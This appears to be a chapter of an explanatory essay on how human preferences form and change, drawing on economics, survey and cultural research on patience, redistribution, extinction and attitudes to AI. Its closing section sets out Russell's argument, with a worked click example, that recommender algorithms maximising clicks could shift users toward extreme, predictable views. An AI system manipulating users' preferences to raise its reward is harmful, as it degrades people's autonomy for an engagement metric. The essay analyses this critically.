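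The same researchers ran a harder test with chocolate. In *Does a Forward-Looking Perspective Affect Self-Control and the Demand for Commitment?* (Alan, Ertac and Gumus, 2020), children who had taken similar lessons planned to eat less of it on the earlier date, and then ate even less than they had planned.

Other attempts to teach patience have had weaker results. Kaiser, Menkhoff and Oberrauch (2023), in *Is Patience Malleable via Educational Intervention?*, combined eleven randomised trials and found that teaching reduced impatience by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, with a margin of error that includes zero. For primary-school children the reduction was about 0.18. Effects seemed to fade by about 20 months, which makes the Turkish follow-up unusual.

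Kaiser and colleagues also ran their own trial with 1,217 people aged 16 to 82 in rural Uganda, so that young people and adults would get the same training. Fifteen months later, the young people had become more patient and were saving more, while the adults' patience hadn't changed. This supports the idea that preferences are easier to change early in life. But the training consisted of four to six hours of teaching on a single day, so the trial doesn't show how several years in a new job or a new country would change an adult's preferences.

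## How far do preferences change when a society changes?

One day of training did not make Ugandan adults more patient, but researchers can't run a trial that puts half a country under a different government for forty years. Wars, reforms and new technologies have occasionally created similar conditions, and economists have compared the people who lived under them with those who did not. It helps to know how much societies differ before asking why.

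### How large the differences are

In 2012 the polling company Gallup surveyed the economic preferences of 80,000 people in 76 countries, which hold about 90 percent of the world's population. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes this Global Preference Survey, which measured patience, risk taking, altruism, trust, and willingness to return favours and to punish unfairness. To measure patience, interviewers asked each person five times to choose between a payment today and a larger one in 12 months. After each answer they adjusted the later payment to bring it closer to the amount at which the person would have no preference. People also rated their own willingness to wait.

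The average person in the United States, Canada and Australia scored 0.73 standard deviations above the world mean for patience, and the average South American scored 0.21 below it. Even with a gap this large, a randomly chosen South American would be more patient than a randomly chosen person from the first group about a quarter of the time, if scores in both regions follow bell curves with the usual spread within a country.

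Differences between countries account for 13.5 percent of the variation in patience, 9 percent in risk taking and 7 percent in willingness to punish. The rest is variation among people in the same country, though careless answers inflate it, as they do in twin studies. Falk and colleagues calculate that if the same person's answers on two occasions correlated at only 0.33, differences between countries would account for about three times as much, or 41 percent for patience. With more typical correlations of 0.5 to 0.6, the share for patience would be between 23 and 27 percent. Even at 41 percent, most of the variation would be among people in the same country.

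The survey's payments were hypothetical, and interviewers told people to assume there would be no inflation, which may be hard for someone whose savings have lost their value twice. Part of what looks like impatience in poorer countries could be reasonable doubt about promises of money. Patience peaks in middle age in rich countries but declines throughout adulthood elsewhere, so results about ageing from one society may not apply in another.

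Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) looked for larger differences in places that surveys seldom reach. *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* reports games played for at least a day's wages in 15 small societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with another. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. The average offer among university students is usually between 40 and 50 percent. It was 26 percent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon and 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

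Responders differed just as much. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers they received, including five that gave them 20 percent of the money or less, whereas the Hadza of Tanzania rejected 43 percent of offers that low. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected many offers of more than half. In their villages, accepting a large gift creates a debt that the giver can call in at an awkward moment, so refusing makes sense.

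Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much people traded in markets and how much their livelihood depended on cooperating outside the family. These two rankings explained 47 percent of the variation in average offers between societies. Age, sex, schooling and wealth explained almost nothing. The researchers say they cannot tell whether markets make people share more or whether people who share more find it easier to trade. The rankings were also subjective, since the fieldworkers made them by lining up and sorting themselves. In addition, the experimenters' methods varied from place to place.

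One comparison avoids some of these problems. In the Ecuadorian village of Conambo, the Achuar and the Quichua live side by side and often marry each other. The same researcher paired players from the two groups at random, so every proposer faced the same chance of having a given offer refused. Achuar players offered 43 percent on average and Quichua players 25 percent. The game offered both groups the same incentives, so it did not contain the difference that Stigler and Becker would look for. With about 15 proposers on each side, the result is fragile, and it could reflect different beliefs about what the other player would accept.

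### Forty-five years in East Germany

The best-known attempt to separate the effect of a political system from the preferences people already had uses the division of Germany. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln argued that the Allies drew the border for military reasons and that incomes on its two sides had been about equal before the war. West Germans could therefore serve as a control group for East Germans, who lived under communism until 1990.

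The economists Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln used a large survey that interviewed the same households repeatedly in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (2006), a draft of a paper published the following year. The survey included questions about who should provide financial security in unemployment, illness and old age, for families, and for people who need care. These questions are at least partly about the collective future, since they concern how a society should look after its members.

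In 1997, seven years after reunification, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans to answer that the state should do most or all of it. The comparison held income, education, occupation and family size constant. The gap was wider among older people. Depending on the question, it was 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier and 3 to 11 points among those born after 1975, who were children when the Berlin Wall fell.

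Self-interest explained about a quarter of the gap, since the East was poorer and received large transfers from the West. Beliefs probably explained some more, because East Germans were more likely to think that social conditions determine how a person's life turns out. Two people can want the same kind of society and still disagree about unemployment benefits if one blames unemployment on bad luck and the other blames it on laziness. It is hard to say how much of the gap would remain if everyone shared the same beliefs.

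By 2002 the gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) concluded that it would take one to two generations to close. This forecast assumed that East Germans' views would keep converging at the same speed, but *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2023) found that convergence had slowed considerably and that East Germans still wanted more redistribution than West Germans 27 years after reunification.

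If people close a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each year, the change should slow over time. A 16-point gap that shrinks by a quarter every five years would fall by 4 points in the first five years, 3 in the next five and just over 2 in the five after that. Nearly 3 points would be left after 30 years.

People born after reunification, who never lived under communism, also differed depending on where their parents came from. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln take this as evidence that parents passed their preferences on, as parents do in Bisin and Verdier's model. The young people's surroundings may have contributed too, since many grew up in poorer regions with East German teachers and neighbours.

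The main weakness of all this research is that the two Germanies may not have started out alike. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that the regions that became East and West already differed on many social and economic measures before the war. The war and the occupying armies then affected them differently, and about a fifth of the East's population fled to the West before 1961. Those who fled were not a random sample. If people who disliked state control were the most likely to leave, those who stayed would have been more favourable to the state even if communism had persuaded nobody.

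Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that if the gap came only from who had left, each person's answers should have stayed the same after 1990, but they changed. Migration therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it could still be part of it. Migration could even account for some of the age pattern, because the people who fled as adults before 1961 belonged to the older generations, where the gap is widest.

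*How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?* compares several groups, including immigrants, with West Germans on the same survey questions. In 1997 Turkish immigrants in the West, who had not lived in East Germany, also wanted more state support than West Germans did for the sick, the old and families, but not for the unemployed. Immigrants from Poland differed clearly from West Germans only on support for the sick. Wanting a strong state is therefore not a reliable sign of a communist past, which also does not always affect preferences in the same way.

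### Schoolbooks, soap operas and stock markets

A political system affects nearly everything at once, so we cannot tell from the German studies whether schools, television or daily life mattered most. Other studies have isolated one of these influences.

Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, studied a reform of Chinese high-school textbooks. The government wanted students to absorb specific political views, which it set out in its documents. Provinces introduced the new books in different years between 2004 and 2010, so students who started school a year apart in the same province could have used different books. The researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University and compared cohorts across provinces. Students who had used the new books viewed China's system of government more favourably, had different views of democracy and were more sceptical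 of free markets. Evidence that they behaved differently was mixed.

Students admitted to Peking University are unusually good at learning what textbooks contain, so some may have given the answers they once needed for an exam. A more favourable view of the government may also be a belief about how well it works rather than a preference. The scepticism about markets is closer to a preference about how society should be organised.

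From the 1960s, the Brazilian network Globo broadcast soap operas watched by much of the country. Most of their leading female characters had one child or none, while real Brazilian families were much larger. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea, 2012) compares births across areas that Globo's signal reached in different years. Once an area had the signal, women there became about 5 percent less likely to give birth in a given year. The effect was strongest among poorer women and among women in the middle or later part of their childbearing years, which suggests that many stopped having children earlier. Parents in these areas were also more likely to name children after soap opera characters, a sign that they were paying attention to the programmes.

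Globo may have expanded first into places where families were already shrinking, though the researchers checked and found little sign of this. The harder problem is that birth numbers, like the census figures for the couple who stopped at two, don't measure what people want. The programmes may only have convinced women who already wanted fewer children that their neighbours would not pity them for having small families.

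In *Depression Babies*, Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel (2011) tested whether living through hard times makes people cautious by combining American surveys from 1960 to 2007 with the stock-market returns each person had lived through. People who had experienced low returns said they were less willing to take financial risks. They were also less likely to own shares, and those who did put less of their money into them. The comparison allowed for age and survey year, so the result does not simply reflect older people's caution or the mood after a crash. Recent returns had more influence than distant ones, especially on young people, who had lived through fewer years.

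This fits Russell's suggestion that direct experience shapes preferences, and it involves no teacher or role model. But people who had seen poor returns also expected poor returns in future, and someone who thinks shares will fall has a good reason to avoid them even if she likes taking risks. The answers about willingness to take risks suggest that preferences changed too, but survey respondents may not separate their attitude to risk from the returns they expect.

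### What migrants bring with them

Bowles's test for separating preferences from prices was to see what people do after they move. Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli came close to applying it in *Culture* (2009), which used the 1970 American census to study women born in the United States to immigrant parents. These women faced American wages, laws and schools, yet those whose parents came from countries with large families tended to have more children, and those whose parents came from countries where more women worked tended to work more. The pattern remained after Fernández and Fogli allowed for education and the husband's characteristics.

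Prices in the old country cannot directly explain this finding, so it counts against the view that societies differ only in their incentives. It is weaker evidence about how the women acquired their preferences. People who emigrate are not typical of their countries, and daughters inherit genes as well as ideas from their parents. Many also grew up among other immigrants, who may have praised or pitied them for the size of their families.

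Oded Galor and Ömer Özak (2016), in *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference*, traced differences in patience to farming conditions centuries ago. A farmer who plants has to give up food now for more food later. Where the climate allowed crops with a high yield for the time they took to grow, farmers gained more by waiting. Galor and Özak argued that patient people in such places prospered, had more surviving children and taught others to wait, so patience became more common. They found that people today whose ancestors came from high-yield regions are more oriented to the long term.

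To reduce the risk that the results only reflected patient farmers settling on the best land, the study used the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1500. Maize and potatoes raised potential yields much more in some places than in others, for reasons unrelated to the people who lived there. The study also looked at children of immigrants, who live in the same country but whose ancestors came from different climates.

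The measures of patience are a weak point. One was the psychologist Geert Hofstede's index, which is based mainly on surveys of IBM employees and includes a question about pride in one's citizenship. Another was whether people thought children should learn thrift. Across countries, Hofstede's index correlated at 0.44 with the measure of patience from Falk and colleagues' survey, and the thrift question at only 0.09. Parents may insist on thrift because they think their children lack it. In the same survey, how suitable a country's land was for farming in general was almost unrelated to patience, although Galor and Özak used yield, which is a different measure.

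### Can a map mislead?

Morgan Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) raised a broader objection to research that links the distant past to the present. Neighbouring places resemble each other in climate, religion, wealth and much else, so they do not provide independent evidence. Kelly replaced the historical variables in well-known studies with artificial ones that were random except that nearby places had similar values. In many cases the artificial variables explained the modern outcome about as well as the real ones had.

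The Global Preference Survey shows how this could happen. The ten most patient countries are all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world, so anything else concentrated there will also correlate with patience. Across countries, patience correlates at 0.45 with the share of Protestants, at 0.48 with distance from the equator and at 0.57 with speaking a language in which people can't leave out the pronoun. It is unlikely that all three cause patience.

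Suppose we take the figure for Protestants and treat the 76 countries as independent. The usual test statistic is

t = r√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²)

With r = 0.45 and n = 76, t is about 4.3, and a correlation this strong would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 attempts. But if the countries form only about ten independent clusters, the effective n is 10, t falls to about 1.4, and a correlation this strong would arise by chance roughly one time in five.

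One such correlation has weakened under closer study. The economist Keith Chen proposed that people save more if their language lets them talk about the future in the present tense, because the future then feels closer. But related languages tend to belong to people with related cultures. In *Future Tense and Economic Decisions* (2015), Seán Roberts, James Winters and Chen himself found that the link weakened when they accounted for this and did not hold in their strictest test.

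Researchers who defend historical explanations can answer that good studies go beyond a single map by comparing regions within one country, adjusting their tests for the resemblance between neighbours, or following migrants. Galor and Özak's evidence from the children of immigrants helps because these children no longer live in their ancestors' climate. But the ancestral countries are still next to each other on the map, so this evidence reduces the problem without solving it. It seems reasonable to treat the agricultural origin of patience as a serious hypothesis, and to put more trust in studies where a school reform or a television signal arrived at a known date.

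### Do adults change, or do new people replace them?

A society's average preferences can shift even if no adult changes their mind, because the young people who replace the old may want different things. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart built a theory on this in *The Silent Revolution* (1977). Surveys asked people what their country's aims should be for the next ten years, with choices such as keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say and protecting free speech. Inglehart called people who chose the first two "materialists" and those who chose the last two "postmaterialists". He argued that people value most what was scarce when they were young and largely keep those priorities afterwards. Europeans who grew up in peace and plenty after 1945 would therefore have different priorities from their parents, and Europe would become more postmaterialist as they replaced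 older generations.

Generational replacement can change a society's preferences only so quickly. If adults live for about 60 years after they turn 18, a sixth of the adult population is new after ten years. Suppose 70 percent of the newcomers favour free speech over low prices, compared with 30 percent of the people they replace. The national share who favour free speech then rises by about 7 points in a decade. If it rises by 20 points, many adults must have changed their minds.

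To see whether individual adults change, researchers need to ask the same people repeatedly, and asking twice is not enough. Imagine a woman who rates the importance of having children at 2 out of 5 in one interview and 4 in the next. She may have changed. Or her settled view may be about 3, and she answered a little low on one day and a little high on another. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used a third interview to tell these apart. Their model predicts the third answer from the first two:

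third answer = α + β[φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α and β are constants estimated from the data, and φ is the weight of the more recent answer. If people really change, the second answer predicts the third better than the first does, and φ is close to 1. If they vary around a settled view, both earlier answers are equally informative, and φ is one half. In that case, people who went from 2 to 4 will on average give the same third answer as people who went from 4 to 2.

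Kiley and Vaisey looked for lasting change in answers to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. On most questions, the answers fitted settled views better than lasting change. People often gave a different answer and then moved back towards their earlier one. Lasting change was somewhat more common among young people, and on questions about public behaviour and prominent political issues.

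Four years in one fairly stable country is a short test, however, because changes too small to see over four years can add up over thirty. Philipp Lersch's *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (2023) used surveys from several countries that had followed people for much longer, and found that many attitudes do shift as people age and their lives change. These shifts were still smaller than the differences people had brought with them from early life.

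The German results are compatible with Kiley and Vaisey's, even though most of the convergence came from individuals moving towards Western views. When Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln restricted their analysis to people who had answered in both 1997 and 2002, about two-thirds of the convergence remained. The other third came from younger generations replacing older ones. Two-thirds of a shift of 2.3 to 6.9 points is roughly 2 to 5 points. For every 100 East Germans, then, two to five more people stopped favouring the state than started to, over five years in a country where almost every institution was new. An average over thousands of people is not just noise, so the shift was real, but it was small enough that most of them could have had settled views.

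East Germans who stayed in the East were at least twice as far from West German views as those who had moved to the West. Living among West Germans may have changed the movers, or people who already shared Western views may have been more eager to move.

Results from a few of the small-scale societies suggest that people's behaviour, at least, can depend on whom they currently live among. Among the Sangu of Tanzania, farmers rejected 5 of 20 offers in the ultimatum game and herders rejected 1 of 20, although Sangu people often switch between farming and herding during their lives. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40 percent, compared with 27 percent in the smaller ones, and people move freely between camps. Henrich and colleagues did not follow anyone from one camp to another, so the difference may arise because more generous people prefer large camps. If people do offer more after moving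 to a larger camp, they have probably learned what those around them expect, and their preferences may not have changed.

Russell's contrast between Rome and the present could have arisen even if no adult's preferences ever changed. If each generation differs slightly from the last, seventy-five generations are more than enough to produce it. Russell also claims that preferences keep changing in adulthood, but panel studies support only a weaker version of this claim. Adults do change, more often when they are young and perhaps more when their circumstances are upended, but over a few years most of them return to roughly where they were. His example of the Third Reich's supporters covers only twelve years. On this evidence, a rapid change in what so many adults did is more likely to have come from fear, new beliefs and existing hatreds that people now felt free to act on than from a wholesale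 change in the futures they preferred.

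## Where do people's ideas of a good or bad future for humanity come from?

People who hope for or dread a particular future for humanity are responding to a picture of it, because nobody has seen humanity die out, lived among machines that outperform people at everything, or experienced the year 2150. People can base other preferences on experience. A couple who want six children have usually met a family with six, and someone who lost her savings in a crash remembers how it felt. But people get most of their pictures of humanity's future from others, through scripture, films, schoolbooks, government plans and, lately, AI-generated text.

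### Who supplies the pictures?

The Dutch sociologist Fred Polak thought that images of the future drive history. In a two-volume work of 1955, which Elise Boulding translated as *The Image of the Future*, he surveyed Western civilisation from classical Greece to parliamentary democracy. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Polak, Fred*, he tried to show that positive images of the future preceded and accompanied every great social transformation in that history. Boulding explains in *Why Imagine The Future?* that Polak wrote for a Europe paralysed by the Second World War and feared people were losing the ability to visualise a "totally other" society. In his view, images inspire intentions, and families, companies and nations then move towards what they imagine through daily choices.

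Futures Garden's *Pull of the Future* retells two of his examples, the resurrection of Israel in the Old Testament and the kingdom of heaven that Jesus proclaimed. People kept believing in both images long after the first believers had died, and millions of children have since learned to hope for the kingdom of heaven.

Polak's thesis is hard to test. He wrote that a culture's images of the future flourish or fade either before the culture itself does or at the same time, but an optimistic image that accompanies prosperity could be a result of it. For example, a merchant in a thriving port has good reason to expect a bright future. A fair test would also have to include movements whose optimistic images of the future were never realized.

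Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study the politics of science, explained more concretely than Polak how a vision of the future takes hold in a country. They call a vision of good social life that a nation builds into its scientific and technical projects a "sociotechnical imaginary". *Containing the Atom* (2009) compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the state as a guardian that would keep a dangerous technology under control, while South Korean governments presented the same technology as a means of national development. Laws, budgets and power stations then sustained each vision, so a child could grow up with it even if nobody argued for it. Jasanoff and Kim identified institutions that sustain a vision, which Polak largely did not, but they didn't measure how many ordinary citizens want that future.

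In a 2004 essay, the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai described the "capacity to aspire", the ability to picture a future and the steps towards it, as a skill that develops with practice. Richer people have more of it, he argued, because they have more chances to try things, see which steps lead to which results and tell each other what they learned. A poor woman in Mumbai may want a good life as much as anyone but know few of the steps that lead to one. Appadurai thought poor people could develop the skill together, and described an alliance of Mumbai slum dwellers who pooled their savings and exhibited houses and toilets they had designed. If he is right, surveys about humanity's future mostly record the ideas of people who have had practice picturing one, while other respondents may repeat what they have heard.

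### Which imagined societies do people support?

If Polak was right, the society that people imagine should affect what they do now. In *Collective futures*, Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013) asked 595 people in eight studies to imagine the year 2050. In one study, the world had limited climate change. In others, abortion laws were looser, marijuana was legal or a religious group had gained power. Participants rated how this society would differ from today's on items such as murder, homelessness, scientific discoveries, community groups, and how caring and honest people would be (Overcoming Bias' *What About The Future Matters?* lists many of the items). The researchers then compared these ratings with participants' present attitudes, such as their willingness to vote for a Muslim politician.

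The expectation that people would be warmer and more moral, which the researchers called benevolence, was the only one linked to support for change in every context, according to Raw Story's *Scientists find visions of a benevolent future society motivate reform* (2013). Expectations about technology mattered for climate change and expectations about crime mattered for marijuana, but neither mattered consistently.

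The studies averaged only about 74 people each, and they measured associations, so people's attitudes may have shaped the futures they imagined. Someone may imagine that legal marijuana would make society kinder because she already wants it legalized. Bain also told Raw Story that the finding "cuts both ways", since an opponent who persuades people that legal marijuana would harm their character could turn them against it. Supporters and opponents may therefore want much the same society but disagree about which laws would bring it about.

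Experiments can show whether a picture of the future has any effect of its own. In *Visioning Sustainable Futures* (2024), people who read a positive description of an ecological society in 2050 found it easier to imagine, thought their own actions would do more to bring it about, and expressed a stronger intention to act. However, people can easily state an intention without acting on it, and believing that their actions would help bring about a future is different from preferring that future. *Collective future thinking and contemporary climate action* adds that people are more likely to act if they view the imagined world positively. These results suggest that a picture can mobilise people who already like the future it shows, but they are weaker evidence that it can make people like that future.

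### How bad would extinction be?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills nearly everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars is greater, because only extinction prevents all later generations from existing.

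Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of this question to the public, with catastrophes that kill 80 or 100 percent of humanity. A little arithmetic shows what the answer depends on. Let everyone alive today count as 1, and let all the people who could live later count as F. If humanity recovers from the smaller catastrophe, the loss is 0.8. Extinction costs 1 + F, so going from 80 to 100 percent adds 0.2 + F. This is the larger step if

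0.2 + F > 0.8

which is true whenever F exceeds 0.6. Someone who still considers the first 80 percent the greater loss is either giving all future generations together less weight than 60 percent of the people alive now, or not thinking about them. She may also hold, as some philosophers do, that people who never exist lose nothing.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question. One version replaced humans with zebras, and another replaced killing with sterilisation, to draw attention away from the victims' deaths. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In a "utopia" version, participants read that humanity would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression unless it died out. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table shows how many people judged extinction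 "uniquely bad", meaning that they saw the difference between 80 and 100 percent as the larger one. It includes only participants who had ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% |

All the differences from the plain question were statistically significant, except for sterilisation in the American sample. Oxford students moved in the same direction, from 37 percent with the plain question to 77 percent with the utopia.

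The researchers also recruited people who considered reducing the risk of such catastrophes their most important cause. Among them, 24 of 28 judged extinction uniquely bad without any prompt, and 35 of 37 did so after reading about the utopia. With such small groups, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### What does a shifting answer show?

The members of the public seem to have had some preference about extinction before anybody asked them, because part of their answer was stable. Across all ten groups in the table, between 78 and 92 percent ranked no catastrophe best and the complete catastrophe worst. The wording changed only their judgment of how far apart the outcomes were.

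The utopia version also changed the facts, and someone with fixed preferences should consider losing a wonderful future worse than losing an ordinary one. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that people expected the future to be roughly as good as the present, and that those who expected a better future judged extinction to be worse. Much of the utopia's effect can therefore be explained without a change in preferences.

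The effect of the long-term reminder is harder to explain this way, since participants presumably knew that extinction leaves no future. The reminder still doubled the share in both countries. Many participants may have cared about later generations all along but not thought about them until reminded. Others may have formed a view on the spot, or taken a cue from the instructions, which put the words about long-term consequences in bold.

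Each participant saw only one version, so the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could follow Kiley and Vaisey's method of repeated interviews and ask the same people again some months later, without the reminder. If the British figure fell back from 50 to 23 percent, the reminder would have produced only a temporary change in people's answers. If it stayed near 50, the reminder would have revealed or created a lasting preference.

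Judgments about what governments should do also depend on how the question is asked. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 percent of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When another sample ranked that goal alongside seven others, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. The ranking is probably the better guide to people's preferences because it made them put some goals below others.

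These rankings were hard to change. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered a risk to a city of one million people. This lowered the median probability at which they thought extinction would deserve top priority from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, but made no clear difference to how they would divide resources between extinction and other problems. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by consequences also did not change these priorities. People's priorities may be settled and not based on calculation, or the training may have been too short for them to apply it to extinction.

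### What do people in different cultures want from AI?

In the Japanese film *Sayonara* (2015), a robot companion reads poems to a dying woman after a nuclear disaster. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu et al., 2024) contrasts this with American films such as *The Terminator*, and traces the difference to how people see themselves. In an "independent" model of the self, a person is separate from her surroundings and acts on them, while in an "interdependent" model she is part of them and adjusts to them. Ge and colleagues expected European Americans to lean towards independence and want control over AI, and Chinese people to lean towards interdependence and want a connection with it. They expected African Americans, who are familiar with both models, to fall in between.

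In a study of 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people, each participant read about one imaginary AI system, such as one that manages a home or monitors endangered animals, then rated how important control and connection were on a scale from 1 to 5. For control, European Americans averaged 4.21, African Americans 4.08 and Chinese participants 3.72. For connection, Chinese participants averaged 3.81, African Americans 3.13 and European Americans 2.61.

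Participants also chose between pairs of descriptions of an ideal AI. The averages imply that 82 percent of Chinese respondents wanted it to have feelings, compared with 44 percent of African Americans and 24 percent of European Americans. For an AI with autonomy, the figures were 76, 48 and 28 percent. Among the Chinese respondents, 59 percent also wanted an AI that needs care from people.

These differences remained after adjustment for age, gender, household income and familiarity with AI. The gap between European Americans and Chinese respondents on control shrank only from 0.49 to 0.44 points, and the gap on connection grew slightly. But the income question used separate scales for the two countries, so it measured how well off people were by local standards rather than how much money they had. Participants rated their familiarity with AI in a single question, which did not measure their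 exposure to robot films or to official enthusiasm for technology.

African Americans valued connection with AI about half a point more than European Americans did. Both groups live under the same federal laws and can buy the same products, so national policy alone can't explain the difference.

The researchers excluded a third of the Chinese participants for failing attention checks, and some of those who remained may also have answered carelessly. If many of them picked answers at random, the group's results would be close to 50 percent. That could explain why 52 percent chose an AI that sets the terms on which it deals with people, but not why 82 percent wanted one with feelings.

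In larger surveys, attitudes toward AI don't divide neatly between East and West. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. South Koreans were among the least worried and Americans among the most, but Brazilians were also among the most worried. Worry is also different from a preference, since it may partly reflect how much people trust their government to regulate AI. And feelings about AI in daily life reveal little about people's views on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, which few respondents are likely to have pictured in detail.

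### Economists and science fiction writers

Russell has tried to get experts to supply a better picture. In his interview with the World Economic Forum, he recalled a dinner at its 2015 meeting in Davos where one distinguished economist after another said that AI and technological unemployment were the biggest problem they faced. In 2019 he suggested that the Forum bring economists and science fiction writers together to describe a world where AI does nearly everything we now call work and where people would like their children to live.

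He thought each group lacked something. Science fiction contains worlds that seem desirable, but economists object that the incentives in them wouldn't work and people would stop doing what the plot depends on. Economists seldom invent anything, and he complained that at Davos they had proposed private unemployment insurance. He hoped to get "imagination tempered by real economic understanding", and then to work out which policies would lead to the futures the participants described.

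The pandemic prevented the meeting he had planned, but a series of workshops took place. In 2021 the Forum published a report on the project, *Positive AI Economic Futures*, which offered several scenarios rather than a single agreed future.

In the interview, Russell favoured a future he traced to the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which people would cultivate "the art of life". Many would earn their living by improving other people's lives, as carers, tutors or coaches. They would have an advantage over machines because humans have similar nervous systems, so anyone who has hit a thumb with a hammer knows what it is like for somebody else. But we know little about how to do such work well, which Russell says is why a babysitter earns $5 an hour and an orthopaedic surgeon $5,000. He thinks science and education would need a long reorientation before such an economy could work.

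Although the workshops were not an experiment and people who attend such events are not very representative of humanity, they illustrate a difficulty with Polak's theory. A picture of the future can be attractive even if the society it describes would collapse, and most people who want that society have no way of checking whether it would.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers life after technology has solved humanity's practical problems, has asked why dystopias outnumber utopias. Part of the reason is probably that stories need conflict. Russell agreed that science fiction writers are fond of dystopias, but he found most of the economists pessimistic too.

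Utopias may also be harder to write than dystopias because a utopia has to get everything right. Suppose a utopia has ten features, 90 percent of readers like each one, and their opinions of different features are unrelated. Only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of readers will like all ten. A dystopia needs just one feature that nearly everybody hates.

The utopia in Schubert and colleagues' experiment was too vague to raise this problem. People were happier in it, but it was otherwise defined mostly by what had disappeared, such as war and crime, and by being better than today "in every conceivable way". A reader who imagined it with affectionate robots and a reader who imagined it with silent ones could both approve of it.

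### Do people everywhere dread the same futures?

Death, pain and subjection appear in nearly every dystopia, and people may fear them without learning to from fiction. Dislike of pain is one of the few preferences people seem to be born with. As for death, Coleman and colleagues found that 69 percent of 185 Americans and 70 percent of 143 Chinese respondents thought human extinction within the next century would be bad, while 7 and 9 percent, respectively, thought it would be good. There is also some agreement about control. Chinese respondents in Ge and colleagues' survey rated control less important than Americans did, but their average was still well above the middle of the scale.

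This is a serious argument against the idea that culture can make people want anything. It fits Russell's claim that people will recognise a catastrophic future when they hear one described. But the studies covered only two countries, and both recruited people who answer surveys online. More than a quarter of each sample also did not call extinction bad, and most of those people considered it neither good nor bad.

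People also need culture to extend an innate dread to humanity as a whole. Coleman and colleagues point out that many religious traditions describe a terrible but temporary upheaval, and that thinkers began to consider a permanent end of the human species only in the Enlightenment. A medieval peasant could fear plague and hellfire, but would have had no preference about human extinction without having the concept. When Americans rated reasons why extinction would be bad, they gave the highest ratings to the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Of these, only the dislike of pain could plausibly be innate.

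People who fear subjection can also disagree about what counts as subjection. In Ge and colleagues' survey, four-fifths of the European Americans wanted AI to work unobtrusively in the background, while two-thirds of the Chinese respondents wanted it to take part in social situations. Someone who fears domination by machines might see that participation as the start of it.

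## Can AI systems change what people want?

Software now chooses many of the posts and videos from which people get their ideas about society and its future. In *Human Compatible*, Russell claims that it also changes its users' preferences. Social media companies typically design their algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items shown. Russell argues that changing people's preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict achieves this better than showing them what they already like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. He cites no study for either statement.

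This argument could fail in several ways. Algorithms might have an incentive to change people, but the ones companies actually use might not act on it. Or real feeds might change people's moods, opinions and habits but not their preferences.

### Why changing someone could pay

Suppose a woman clicks on 30 percent of the posts in a varied feed. If the feed fills up with angry political posts instead, she clicks on only 20 percent of the first 20. By then she has become absorbed in politics, and she clicks on half of everything that follows. Over 100 posts, the varied feed gets 30 clicks and the angry one gets

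0.2 × 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 44

An algorithm that maximizes only the next click would never start showing her angry posts, because she clicks on them less at first. One that maximizes total clicks over more than 30 posts would. But this incentive depends on how likely people are to change. If the angry posts change her with probability p, and otherwise she keeps clicking on 20 percent of them, the expected total is 20 + 24p, which is more than 30 only if p is above about 42 percent.

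Russell limits his claim in an endnote. Simple supervised learning, which predicts clicks from past examples, may not have this effect. He expects it from algorithms that take account of the user's state or history and use either reinforcement learning or "bandit" methods, which try different options and favour the most successful. He also mentions A/B testing, in which a company gives two versions of its software to different groups of users and compares the results. If one version makes its users more predictable during the test, it will get more clicks and the company will keep it, even though nobody intended to change the users.

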